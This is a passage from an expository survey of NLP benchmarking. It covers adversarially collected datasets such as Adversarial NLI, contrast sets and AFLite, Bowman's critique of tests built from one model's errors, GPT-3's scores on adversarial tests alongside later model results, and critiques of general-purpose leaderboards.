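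The test sets contain only confirmed failures of the model. The training sets also include hypotheses the model labelled correctly. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had workers try to fool it.

In the first round, workers tried to write examples that BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, would misclassify. In the second, they did the same against several copies of RoBERTa with additional training on a fact-verification dataset and the first round's data. In the third, they faced RoBERTa models also trained on the second round's data, and the passages included news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

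| Round | Model attacked | Its score on that round's test | RoBERTa trained on all rounds | RoBERTa trained on all rounds, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 0.0 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 19.3 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 20.4 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

BERT scored exactly zero by design. In the later rounds, the system picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt. Only that model had to misclassify the hypothesis, so the others could still get it right. They nevertheless scored far below chance, which shows that the models shared most of their weaknesses.

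This method discourages any cue that the attacked model relies on. If the model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it will correctly label a contradiction that contains "not" but may mislabel an entailed sentence that does. The old cues stopped working on the three test sets, where a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%. But workers who keep using the same trick can create the opposite cue, and a hypothesis-only model whose training included the new data scored between 43% and 50%.

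In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored only two or three points higher with both the passage and the hypothesis than with the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data might be responsible, but rejected this because RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI. They concluded that the test items were too hard for the model. This seems right, but it also means that RoBERTa's scores of 44% and 49% on these rounds are hardly evidence that it inferred answers from the passage.

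The items are more demanding than SNLI's. In a sample of 500 from each round, an expert judged that 58% required reasoning with facts or outside knowledge, 27% involved numbers or quantities, and only 3% were ambiguous or doubtfully labelled.

### Small edits that change the answer

Another way to neutralise a cue is to edit an item just enough to change its label and keep both versions. Niven and Kao's negated claims and the Balanced COPA dataset use this method. In 2020, two groups applied it more widely.

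In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label fitted each one, without making unnecessary changes. In a review, for instance, a worker might replace "gripping" with "tedious" and leave the rest alone. If most reviews of horror films in the original data are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. Adding a revised copy of each of these reviews, with the opposite label, removes that correlation.

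Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the revised ones, and vice versa. Those trained on both did well on both. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reported that models trained on such revisions also did better on data from other sources.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues used small edits only for testing. Researchers who knew a dataset well made small, meaningful changes to some of its test items, usually changing the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured how often a model gets every item in a set right. If an edit changes the right answer, a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets at least one wrong. Across ten datasets, models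 did worse on the edited items than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

Paired edits cancel cues in the text that the two versions share, but the edit itself can become a cue, as "not" probably did in the argument test ARCT. Contrast sets also depend on their editors' judgment about which changes matter, though the editors did not choose items based on whether a model failed on them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) counts contrast sets among the more careful ways to evaluate models and instead criticizes tests made up of items that a model got wrong.

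### What a score on another model's errors means

Bowman, one of the creators of SNLI, argues that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero.

Suppose model A gets 95% of 10,000 ordinary items right, and we make a new test from the 500 it gets wrong. A scores 0% on it. Model B also gets 500 of the ordinary items wrong. If its errors are independent of A's, it will miss about 5% of the new test, or 25 items, and score 95%. If it shares four in five of A's errors, it will miss 400 items and score 20%. In general, B's score is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of A's errors that B also makes, so the new test measures how similar B's errors are to A's. Two models that are equally accurate on ordinary items can score 75 points apart on it.

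The new test can also rank models in the wrong order. A much weaker model that misses 20% of ordinary items, with errors independent of A's, would score 80% on the new test. It would beat A, and it would beat B by 60 points if B shares most of A's errors.

Adversarial NLI produced a similar result. On the second round's test, BERT trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 28.9%. The RoBERTa that the workers had attacked scored 19.3%, even though it was about four points better than BERT on MultiNLI. Its score was so low because the test included only confirmed errors. Across all the hypotheses that workers wrote to fool them in that round, the attacked models agreed with the intended label on 83%, and only 8% were confirmed errors.

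Bowman also discusses items on which careful people disagree. Many disagreements about labels reflect differences in judgment, so even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes differ from the majority. Le Bras and colleagues' human score for SNLI implies that an individual annotator differs from the consensus on about 12% of items. An annotator tested only on the items where they differed would score 0%, but this would not show that they cannot understand English. Checking labels, as Nie and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not affect the arithmetic of shared errors.

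Bowman accepts that AFLite largely avoids the zero-score problem, because it filters examples using many weak classifiers rather than the failures of one strong model. He still thinks it can distort absolute scores by any amount, and he criticizes Bender and colleagues for citing low scores on filtered data as evidence that language models do not understand language.

The failures still matter despite this argument. People scored 94% or more on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so most of the items BERT got wrong have clear answers, and BERT lacked some ability that people have. A low score shows that such errors exist and what they look like. To learn how common they are, we need a sample that wasn't selected for them.

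### Comparing models and collecting training data

An adversarially built benchmark might still rank models correctly, even if its scores mean little. Bowman treats this as a separate question in his paper. Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested it with AFLite in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense tests, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, with each of 18 pretrained models in turn, then ranked fine-tuned versions of the same models on every filtered set.

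Filtering with stronger models produced tests that were harder for nearly every model evaluated. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest version of DeBERTa. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter deletes the items that simple heuristics solve and keeps those that contradict the heuristics, so weak models score below chance on the remaining items.

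Model rankings changed with the choice of filter, and on SNLI and MultiNLI they bore little relation to the rankings on the full sets. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly, as one would expect from Bowman's argument. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of items on which annotators disagreed. But on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. One likely reason for the difference is that scores on the filtered NLI sets all lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank, whereas most scores on the commonsense tests stayed far above chance.

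Phang and colleagues also found that Adversarial NLI was harder for all models and seemed to put the models it was built to fool at a particular disadvantage, though they had few such datasets to study. They do not rule out this way of building tests. The evidence suggests that a filtered test can separate models of very different strength if their scores stay far enough above chance, but is unreliable for measuring small differences, especially when one of the models resembles the one used for filtering.

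Data written to fool models may be more useful for training. Adding the Adversarial NLI data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81% without lowering its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. But the new data also came from different passages and workers than the old, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing examples to fool a model.

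Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of writing questions to fool a model. They had 741 crowd workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned the workers to try to fool BERT or a similar model named ELECTRA, or to write questions without any model. All groups saw the same passages, and workers facing a model earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on equally sized sets of questions from each condition.

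Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored six to nine points higher on three of these tests than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. But adversarial training usually made models worse on 12 datasets from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added the adversarial questions to an existing training set. They also noticed that the adversarial questions more often required numerical reasoning, so workers who try to fool a model seem to concentrate on the kinds of question it finds hard. Training on such questions targets the model's weaknesses, but the questions are less typical of the task.

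In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further than his paper and said that these sets cannot measure relative performance either. He still considered the method promising for training data, for analysing model behaviour and for comparing the robustness of a known group of models. For benchmarks, he recommended using it to identify phenomena worth testing, then hiring careful workers to write a representative sample of them and checking every item thoroughly. This is slower, but he thought such tests could be small, because pretrained models no longer need a large training set with each benchmark.

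## GPT-3 on adversarially built tests, 2020

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Adversarial NLI, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, whose makers had written or filtered the items to defeat earlier models. GPT-3 came close to fine-tuned models on WinoGrande and HellaSwag but did little better than guessing on most of Adversarial NLI. One group of researchers thought the Adversarial NLI result might mean the task needed radically new ideas, while Brown and colleagues saw the first signs of progress. The best models in a 2026 comparison get about three quarters of the same items right, although they differ from GPT-3 in much more than size.

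### Answering without fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. They tested every model with zero, one and a few solved examples in the prompt. "A few" meant 50 for Adversarial NLI and WinoGrande, 32 for the SuperGLUE tasks and 20 for HellaSwag.

GPT-3's answer was the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. On HellaSwag, the options are the four endings of a scene. On WinoGrande, the researchers instead put each of the two nouns in the blank and compared the probabilities of the rest of the sentence. On an NLI task, the prompt contains the premise and then a question such as "Manhattan comes cheap. true, false, or neither?", and the options are the labels.

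HellaSwag and WinoGrande are close to the text prediction GPT-3 was trained to do. An NLI item requires the model to name the relation between two passages, which people seldom do in ordinary writing.

| Test | Chance | No examples | One example | A few examples | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 33 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 33 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 50.7 |
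| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 33 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| RTE | 50 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| Word-in-Context | 50 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

For RTE and Word-in-Context, the scores with a few examples come from private test sets and the other GPT-3 scores from development sets.

### Adversarial NLI

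The seven smaller models scored around 33% on all three rounds, with all 63 scores (one for each combination of model, round and number of examples) between 30.6% and 36.0%. GPT-3 itself was hardly better on round 2, and giving it solved examples did not help.

On Round 3, however, GPT-3 scored 40.2% with 50 examples, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 34.5%. Brown and colleagues warn that the development set has only 1,500 items and estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, which matches the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 1,500. GPT-3's score is almost six standard deviations above chance, so a lucky sample of items can't explain it, even though it is the best of the model's nine scores on Adversarial NLI.

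Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system on round 3. GPT-3 scored 40.2%, the best system scored 48.3%, and chance is 33.3%, so the share is (40.2 − 33.3)/(48.3 − 33.3), or 46%. The same calculation gives 9% for round 1 and 4% for round 2. The round 3 share is so large partly because the best system also scored low on that round.

Fine-tuned models also benefited from cues in the Adversarial NLI training data that had little to do with inference. With these cues, Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 42.8% on round 3 from the hypothesis alone, more than GPT-3 scored with both the passage and the hypothesis. GPT-3's fifty examples were hardly enough to convey such cues, so the gap between it and the best system overstates how far behind it was in inference.

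The way workers wrote the items probably does not explain the low scores either. The workers were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, not GPT-3, and by Bowman's argument a model that made the same errors as those two would score well below chance. The smaller GPT-3 models scored at chance, as expected of models that cannot do the task at all, and they did about as badly on RTE, an ordinary NLI test.

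### Comparing two sentences

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is a two-label NLI task in SuperGLUE. In one item, the passage is about a bet on the existence and mass of the top quark, a particle discovered in 1995. The hypothesis is that the top quark is the last of the six kinds of quark predicted by the standard model of physics. The hypothesis is true, but the right answer is "false" because the passage does not establish it.

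With 32 examples, the six smallest models scored between 47% and 56% on the RTE development set, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 60.6% and GPT-3 scored 72.9%. On the private test set, GPT-3 scored 69.0%, close to the 71.7% of a fine-tuned BERT large but more than 20 points below the best fine-tuned model. CommitmentBank, another NLI task in SuperGLUE, has three labels. GPT-3 scored 75.6% on it and BERT 83.6%. On macro F1, which counts every label equally, GPT-3 scored only 52.0 and BERT 75.7, so GPT-3 must have done badly on at least one label.

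GPT-3's weakest result was on Word-in-Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In one item, the first sentence is about an outfitter providing everything needed for a safari, and the second is about a man going to a specialist outfitter to buy boots. The answer is "no", presumably because one outfitter equips expeditions and the other is a shop. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set, while BERT scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question, and none worked well.

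Other publications give GPT-3's Word-in-Context score as 55.3%, which is its score on the development set, also with a few examples. The test score is safer to cite because researchers can compare prompts on a development set before choosing one. The 0.0% score with no examples cannot be a real measure of ability, because a model would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to get every yes-or-no question wrong. The likely cause is how the researchers extracted or scored the model's responses.

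Brown and colleagues noticed that the weak results all came from tasks that involve comparing two sentences or short texts. On COPA, by contrast, GPT-3 scored 92.0%, compared with 70.6% for BERT and 94.8% for the best fine-tuned model. They suggested that GPT-3's architecture might explain the weak results. Unlike BERT, GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, so it processes the premise without access to the hypothesis. They expected a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size to do better after fine-tuning.

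Task format is another possible explanation. COPA, like HellaSwag, can be posed as text prediction, which is hard to do with Word-in-Context. Brown and colleagues did not train a two-way model at GPT-3's scale, so their results could not separate the two explanations.

### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

GPT-3 scored 77.7% on WinoGrande, just below a fine-tuned RoBERTa (79%) and well below people (94.0%). RoBERTa had trained on about 41,000 of the questions. GPT-3 was given at most 50 examples, too few to teach it the dataset's own cues, and it scored 70.2% with none. With 50 examples, accuracy rose with model size, from 51.3% for the smallest model to 70.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 77.7% for GPT-3. This is good evidence that the larger models had learned something useful from ordinary text. The comparison with RoBERTa is probably unfair, because Sakaguchi and colleagues had used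 RoBERTa to filter the questions.

On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 79.3% when given solved examples. It beat a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters (75.4%) but trailed the leading fine-tuned system, ALUM (85.6%), which was ten points below people. Without examples, accuracy rose with model size from 33.7% for the smallest version of GPT-3 to 78.9% for the largest, so the examples made almost no difference to the largest model's score. The 350-million-parameter version, about as big as BERT large, scored 43.6% with no training on the task, close to the 47.3% that BERT reached after training on it.

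HellaSwag is somewhat weaker evidence than WinoGrande, because its wrong endings are machine-written while its correct ones are human-written. GPT-3 learned mostly from human writing, so it may assign higher probability to human endings regardless of the scene. This would raise its score without any fine-tuning, and better language models would benefit more.

GPT-3 may also have memorised test items, since its training text came largely from the internet. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test items from that text, but a bug left some in. They later compared scores on whole benchmarks with scores on the items that did not overlap with the training text. They found 132 of the 273 original Winograd puzzles in the training text, though leaving out the suspect items lowered GPT-3's score by only 2.6%. They did not flag WinoGrande, HellaSwag or Adversarial NLI for contamination.

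### Two readings of the same scores

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) discussed GPT-3's scores within months in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. Williams and Kiela had helped to build Adversarial NLI. The paper argued that NLI was clearly not solved, even though models were approaching the limit of what SNLI and MultiNLI could measure, and cited GPT-3's near-chance performance on Adversarial NLI as part of its case. It concluded that the dataset's difficulty for such a huge model suggested "that it may require radically new ideas".

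Brown and colleagues had drawn a milder conclusion from the same scores and from RTE. They agreed that NLI was still very difficult for language models, but added that the models were "only just beginning to show signs of progress". Williams and colleagues quoted this sentence in their introduction, so the two groups disagreed about what 40.2% on round 3 meant, not about the facts. Brown and colleagues saw it as the start of an improvement that none of the smaller models had shown. Williams and colleagues did not discuss it separately and described GPT-3 as "not much above chance" on the dataset as a whole, which is also accurate.

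The main contribution of Williams and colleagues was to label all 3,200 development items with the kinds of reasoning that determine the answer, which took a linguist several hundred hours. As Nie and colleagues had found in a smaller sample, most items need outside knowledge and few have doubtful labels, so bad labels can't explain the low scores. In the full set, the share of items that depend on numbers fell from 41% in round 1 to 20% in round 3.

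They also measured how much probability various fine-tuned models gave to the right label. On round 3, the highest average that any of the seven listed models reached in any broad category of reasoning was 0.42. A model that gave every label equal probability would average 0.33. The workers had written this round against RoBERTa models, which put the listed RoBERTa models at some disadvantage, but the weakness was general and many of the models made similar mistakes.

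GPT-3's result is less useful as an argument against scaling because models hundreds of times smaller also did badly on round 3, even after training on Adversarial NLI data. The dataset was hard for every method available in 2020, and a failure they all shared does not show which of them will eventually work. Brown and colleagues had also not fine-tuned GPT-3, so nobody knew how well a model of its size would do with the training the smaller models had.

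The evidence for optimism was thin too. Brown and colleagues had only one score clearly above chance on round 3, after seven flat results. They had better evidence on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Another research group had noted that doubling model size improved results on it by only 1.5%, and argued that expanding hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score by 8 points with no examples and by 18 points with a few. Results on one kind of task were evidently a poor guide to results on another, since the same model was close to guessing on round 2 of Adversarial NLI.

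In their section on limitations, Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure text prediction was likely to hit limits and that another approach would probably have to supplement it. They mentioned learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning and training on images.

### Scores since 2020

Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021, has 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. On round 2 of Adversarial NLI, it scored 36.6% with no examples, 39.7% with one and 39.6% with a few. Its few-example score is 5.6 points above GPT-3's and about a third of the way from chance to the 51.4% scored by InfoBERT, the best fine-tuned model of the time.

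Megatron-Turing NLG's other gains over GPT-3 were small. With a few examples, it scored 78.9% on WinoGrande and 82.4% on HellaSwag, one and three points more than GPT-3, while the fine-tuned UNICORN had reached about 91% and 94%. On Word-in-Context it scored 58.5%, compared with GPT-3's 55.3% on the development set. With no examples, DeepMind's Gopher, another large model, scored 70.2% on WinoGrande and 79.2% on HellaSwag, almost the same as GPT-3. In 2021, increasing model size alone did little to improve scores on these tests.

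Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight much newer models on Adversarial NLI and RTE. They mainly studied the effects of altering the inputs, but they also report scores on the unaltered items. They gave the models no solved examples and asked for a one-word answer. Seven models answered without reasoning first. Grok 4.7 did reason first, and they tested it on only the first 400 items of each task.

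| Model | Adversarial NLI, average of three rounds | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, a few examples | 37.0 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 87.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 88.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 91.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 88.8 |

The scores in the GPT-3 row come from Brown and colleagues, and the RTE score in that row is from the development set. The scores in all the other rows come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. The RoBERTa score on Adversarial NLI is for the large version that Nie and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds, and the RoBERTa score on RTE is for the base version.

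Qwen3.8-27B has about a sixth of GPT-3's parameters but gets twice as many Adversarial NLI items right, and it beats the fine-tuned RoBERTa by 19 points. Some of the lower scores in the table may understate what a model can do. Muse Glimmer, for example, favours one answer on MultiNLI, which lowers its accuracy even on unaltered inputs.

The new models could have seen the items during training, because Adversarial NLI has been public since its release. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text for OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found passages from 72% of round 1 items and 71% of round 2 items, as expected, since the passages come from Wikipedia. But they found only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses from Adversarial NLI and MultiNLI. A model cannot memorise the answers without the hypotheses, so memorisation probably explains little of OLMo's score.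 The check does not cover the closed models, or any later training stage in which developers may have used NLI datasets.

Perfect accuracy may not be a sensible target either. One hypothesis in the dataset is that the film title *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The passage mentions a film from 1978 and a remake from 2004, and the official label is entailment because those ages were correct in 2019, when the worker wrote the item. A model that calculated the ages from the current year could now reasonably reject it.

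### What became of the 2020 inferences

The suggestion that Adversarial NLI might require radically new ideas has not held up well. The strongest evidence against it comes from OLMo 3, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Like GPT-3, these models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, yet the 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% without being given any examples. Developers have changed training data and methods in many ways since 2020, and a sceptic could count some of these changes as new ideas. But Brown and colleagues had already proposed reinforcement learning and learning from people in the GPT-3 paper, so these were hardly a departure from what defenders of large models had in mind.

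The architectural explanation in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" has also become much less convincing. OLMo 3 processes text from left to right, and its smaller version scored 87.0% on RTE, 16 points more than a fine-tuned RoBERTa base, which processes text in both directions. Bidirectional processing may still help a model of a given size, but it is not necessary for comparing two sentences.

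The later scores do not show that more parameters would have been enough. OLMo 3 7B has one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters but scores 14 points higher on Adversarial NLI, so something other than parameter count must explain the difference, most likely more and better training text. Only the increase in the amount of text is clearly part of the scaling hypothesis.

Larger size seems to help when the training data stay the same. The two OLMo models were trained on the same text, and the larger one scores 10 points higher on Adversarial NLI. On MultiNLI, the older benchmark, they score 88.8% and 89.3%, so the improvement hardly shows there.

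Williams and colleagues were right that high scores on SNLI and MultiNLI did not mean NLI was solved. Six years later, OLMo 3 32B still scores 28 points lower on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI, and Qwen3.8-27B 14 points lower. Some of this difference arises because Adversarial NLI's items were selected to be difficult. Grok 4.7 is the only model in the comparison that scores higher on Adversarial NLI (77.9%) than on MultiNLI (71.8%). It is also the only one that reasons before it answers, but one model and 400 items per task are too few to establish that reasoning is the cause.

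## Criticism of general-purpose leaderboards, 2019–2021

GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks. Across COPA, RTE, CommitmentBank and Word-in-Context, GPT-3 has an average accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 73.9% for the fine-tuned BERT. Without Word-in-Context, GPT-3 leads by 78.9% to 75.3%. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examined this effect by ranking models on different combinations of SuperGLUE tasks. Between 2019 and 2021, several critics went further and objected to treating any such average as a measure of progress in language understanding. Other researchers accepted most of the complaints but wanted to repair the benchmarks.

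### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues took the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a Sesame Street storybook of 1974. In the story, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for things you find on a wall, one for carrots and one called simply the Tall Hall. When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a last door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that people who treat GLUE as a test of general language understanding make the museum's mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

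1. Understanding language is an open-ended ability. It takes world knowledge, common sense and some idea of what the other person has in mind, as well as knowledge of the language.
2. A benchmark is a finite set of data that particular people put together for a particular purpose.
3. A score on a benchmark supports a claim about an ability only if the tasks represent that ability.
4. The designers of GLUE and SuperGLUE did not choose their tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of language understanding.
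5. A rising score therefore shows progress on those tasks, which is not the same as progress in language understanding.

The third step is to demand construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. A vocabulary quiz might give a person the same mark every week and still be a poor measure of how well they write.

The evidence for the fourth step is how the designers chose the tasks. They asked colleagues for suggestions and narrowed them down mainly by licensing, data format and room for improvement over existing models. Raji and colleagues attribute this procedure to GLUE, but it describes SuperGLUE. They object that the collection does not map out the skills that understanding requires. It omits pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean, and does not properly test negation. All the tasks are in English, and GLUE's involve only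 judgments about one sentence or a pair of sentences.

Critics also object that the benchmarks mix knowledge of a language with knowledge of the world. Someone who knows English grammar can use it on any topic, but there is always more to know about the world. Readers cannot tell from a single score which kind of knowledge a model lacks.

Early benchmarks had a more modest role. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at the American defence research agency DARPA promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same public training data, and a referee scored their systems on a fixed task. The tasks were practical, such as speech recognition and machine translation, so researchers could compare the test with the job. According to Raji and colleagues, general benchmarks apply the same method to performance in the abstract, where there is no job to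 compare the test with.

Critics of general-purpose leaderboards were disputing claims that developers and benchmark designers had actually made. When DeBERTa passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE in January 2021, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE's designers had been more careful, but they too described the benchmark as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding.

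The museum comparison is a limited criticism, however, because a test can be informative without covering everything. A poll of a thousand people can reveal a good deal about a country if the pollsters choose them well. The more serious charge is that nobody chose the tasks well, which leaves open whether somebody could. Even a badly chosen set of tasks might predict performance on other tasks, and experiments could test whether it does.

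Averaging scores across tasks is a separate problem, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who pointed out in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. GLUE weights its tasks equally, so a point gained on film reviews counts as much as a point gained on NLI, and no theory of language supports that weighting.

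### What users want from a model

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) frame the objection in terms of utility, the economic term for the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer of models, an approach they admit is unorthodox, to compare what it rewards with what people who build language software need. Higher accuracy increases utility for both, other things being equal, but they differ in three ways.

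A leaderboard rewards accuracy only when it improves a model's rank. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, a simple word-counting system scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a large BERT-based system 92%. A small, fast model that scored 85% could be very useful to a company that cannot run the large one, but they expect few people to build it because it would not reach the top. It would still come second, however, so the argument works better for a crowded leaderboard like SNLI's, where most of the submitted models were large and already scored above 85%.

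Rankings also ignore a model's size, energy use, training time and speed, even though a model may be too expensive for most people to use. GPT-3 had the best results on several few-shot tasks, but OpenAI let outsiders use it only through a restricted-access interface. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that researchers build more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its measured language ability. They think there would be more such models if leaderboards rewarded efficiency.

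Neither of these points casts doubt on the accuracy figures, since a model can be slow and expensive and still understand language better than its predecessor. Their remaining point, about robustness, bears directly on shortcut learning. Leaderboard scores don't measure whether a model keeps working on unfamiliar data or treats different groups of people equally well. The hundred copies of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained would have scored nearly the same on a leaderboard, although some handled swapped subjects and objects far better than others.

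Because users have different needs, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures on size, speed and energy use and let users choose how much each one counts, rather than replace one universal ranking with another. To build a ranking for a whole group, researchers could ask its members what they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) puts part of this into practice. Researchers upload the model rather than its answers, and the platform measures memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy.

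### Rankings that reward compute

Anna Rogers made a related argument in a June 2019 blog post, *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards*. As *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) summarises it, leaderboards rank models only by task score, regardless of how much data, computation and training time they used. A laboratory can therefore rise by spending more on a known method, which is a serious defect if the ranking is meant to identify better methods. Rogers concluded that a top score obtained with more data and compute is not research news. The same summary repeats an estimate that XLNet, a successor to BERT, cost around $250,000 to train and beat BERT by only 1% to 2% on three quarters of the datasets.

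In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) collected figures on the amount of text involved, most of which he estimated from file sizes.

| Learner | Date of publication | Words of text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion |
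| A person before adulthood | – | under 0.1 billion |

T5 learned from about 40 times as much text as BERT and at least 1,300 times as much as a person encounters while growing up. It scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, about 20 points more than BERT. Linzen attributes this gain mainly to scale, because the two models have similar designs and training objectives. A leaderboard that ranks them together mixes the effects of design, data and computing power, and it disadvantages models that learn well from little text.

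Some researchers replied that people also learn language by seeing and acting, so comparing word counts is misleading. Linzen doubts that any plausible amount of other experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He proposes to test this by training models on text together with images and other data, and measuring how much the added data helps.

Rogers and Linzen make a good case against using such rankings to compare designs, but their case does not show that the gains were unreal. Someone who believes the scaling hypothesis would welcome T5's result, because a known design had done much better with more data and computation. Linzen wants a model that learns language as efficiently as people do and extends it to new situations the way they do. He grants that models like T5 have considerable value in applications but describes the direction of progress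 as at best orthogonal to his goal.

Linzen's second objection, to drawing training and test items from the same collection, does call into question what the scores mean, because such a test cannot expose a shortcut. He adds that the usual comparison with people is arguably unfair, since only the model has had long exposure to the dataset's quirks. He suggests, not entirely seriously, giving people the same amount of exposure.

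He therefore proposed a "Generalization Leaderboard". Every model would learn from the same moderately sized text collections, some with fewer than 100 million words. Researchers would train and test each model separately in several languages. Experts would write test items based on how a competent reader should behave, without targeting particular models' weaknesses. Nobody would fine-tune a model on the benchmark. Each entry would show scores for separate kinds of sentence as well as an average.

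GPT-3 appeared the same month. Brown and colleagues met one of these conditions by not fine-tuning it on the benchmarks, but went against another by training it on far more text than Linzen proposed.

### Four requirements for a sound benchmark

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that benchmarking was "broken" because unreliable systems scored so highly that a better system could hardly show that it was better. But they wanted to keep the ordinary kind of test, which uses a fixed set of items drawn from the same source as the training data, and they listed four requirements for it.

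Bowman and Dahl's first criterion is validity. If one system clearly outscores another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The items therefore need to cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and contain so few artifacts that a model cannot come near human scores without the intended skill. They know of no simple way to check whether a benchmark meets this criterion.

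They also require reliable labels. Some disagreements between annotators come from carelessness, but others are legitimate. Whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich" depends on what counts as a sandwich, and American regulators have disagreed with most speakers about that. An earlier study they cite found that about 20% of the items in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. A model that learns which answer most annotators give can outscore a person who reports an honest opinion.

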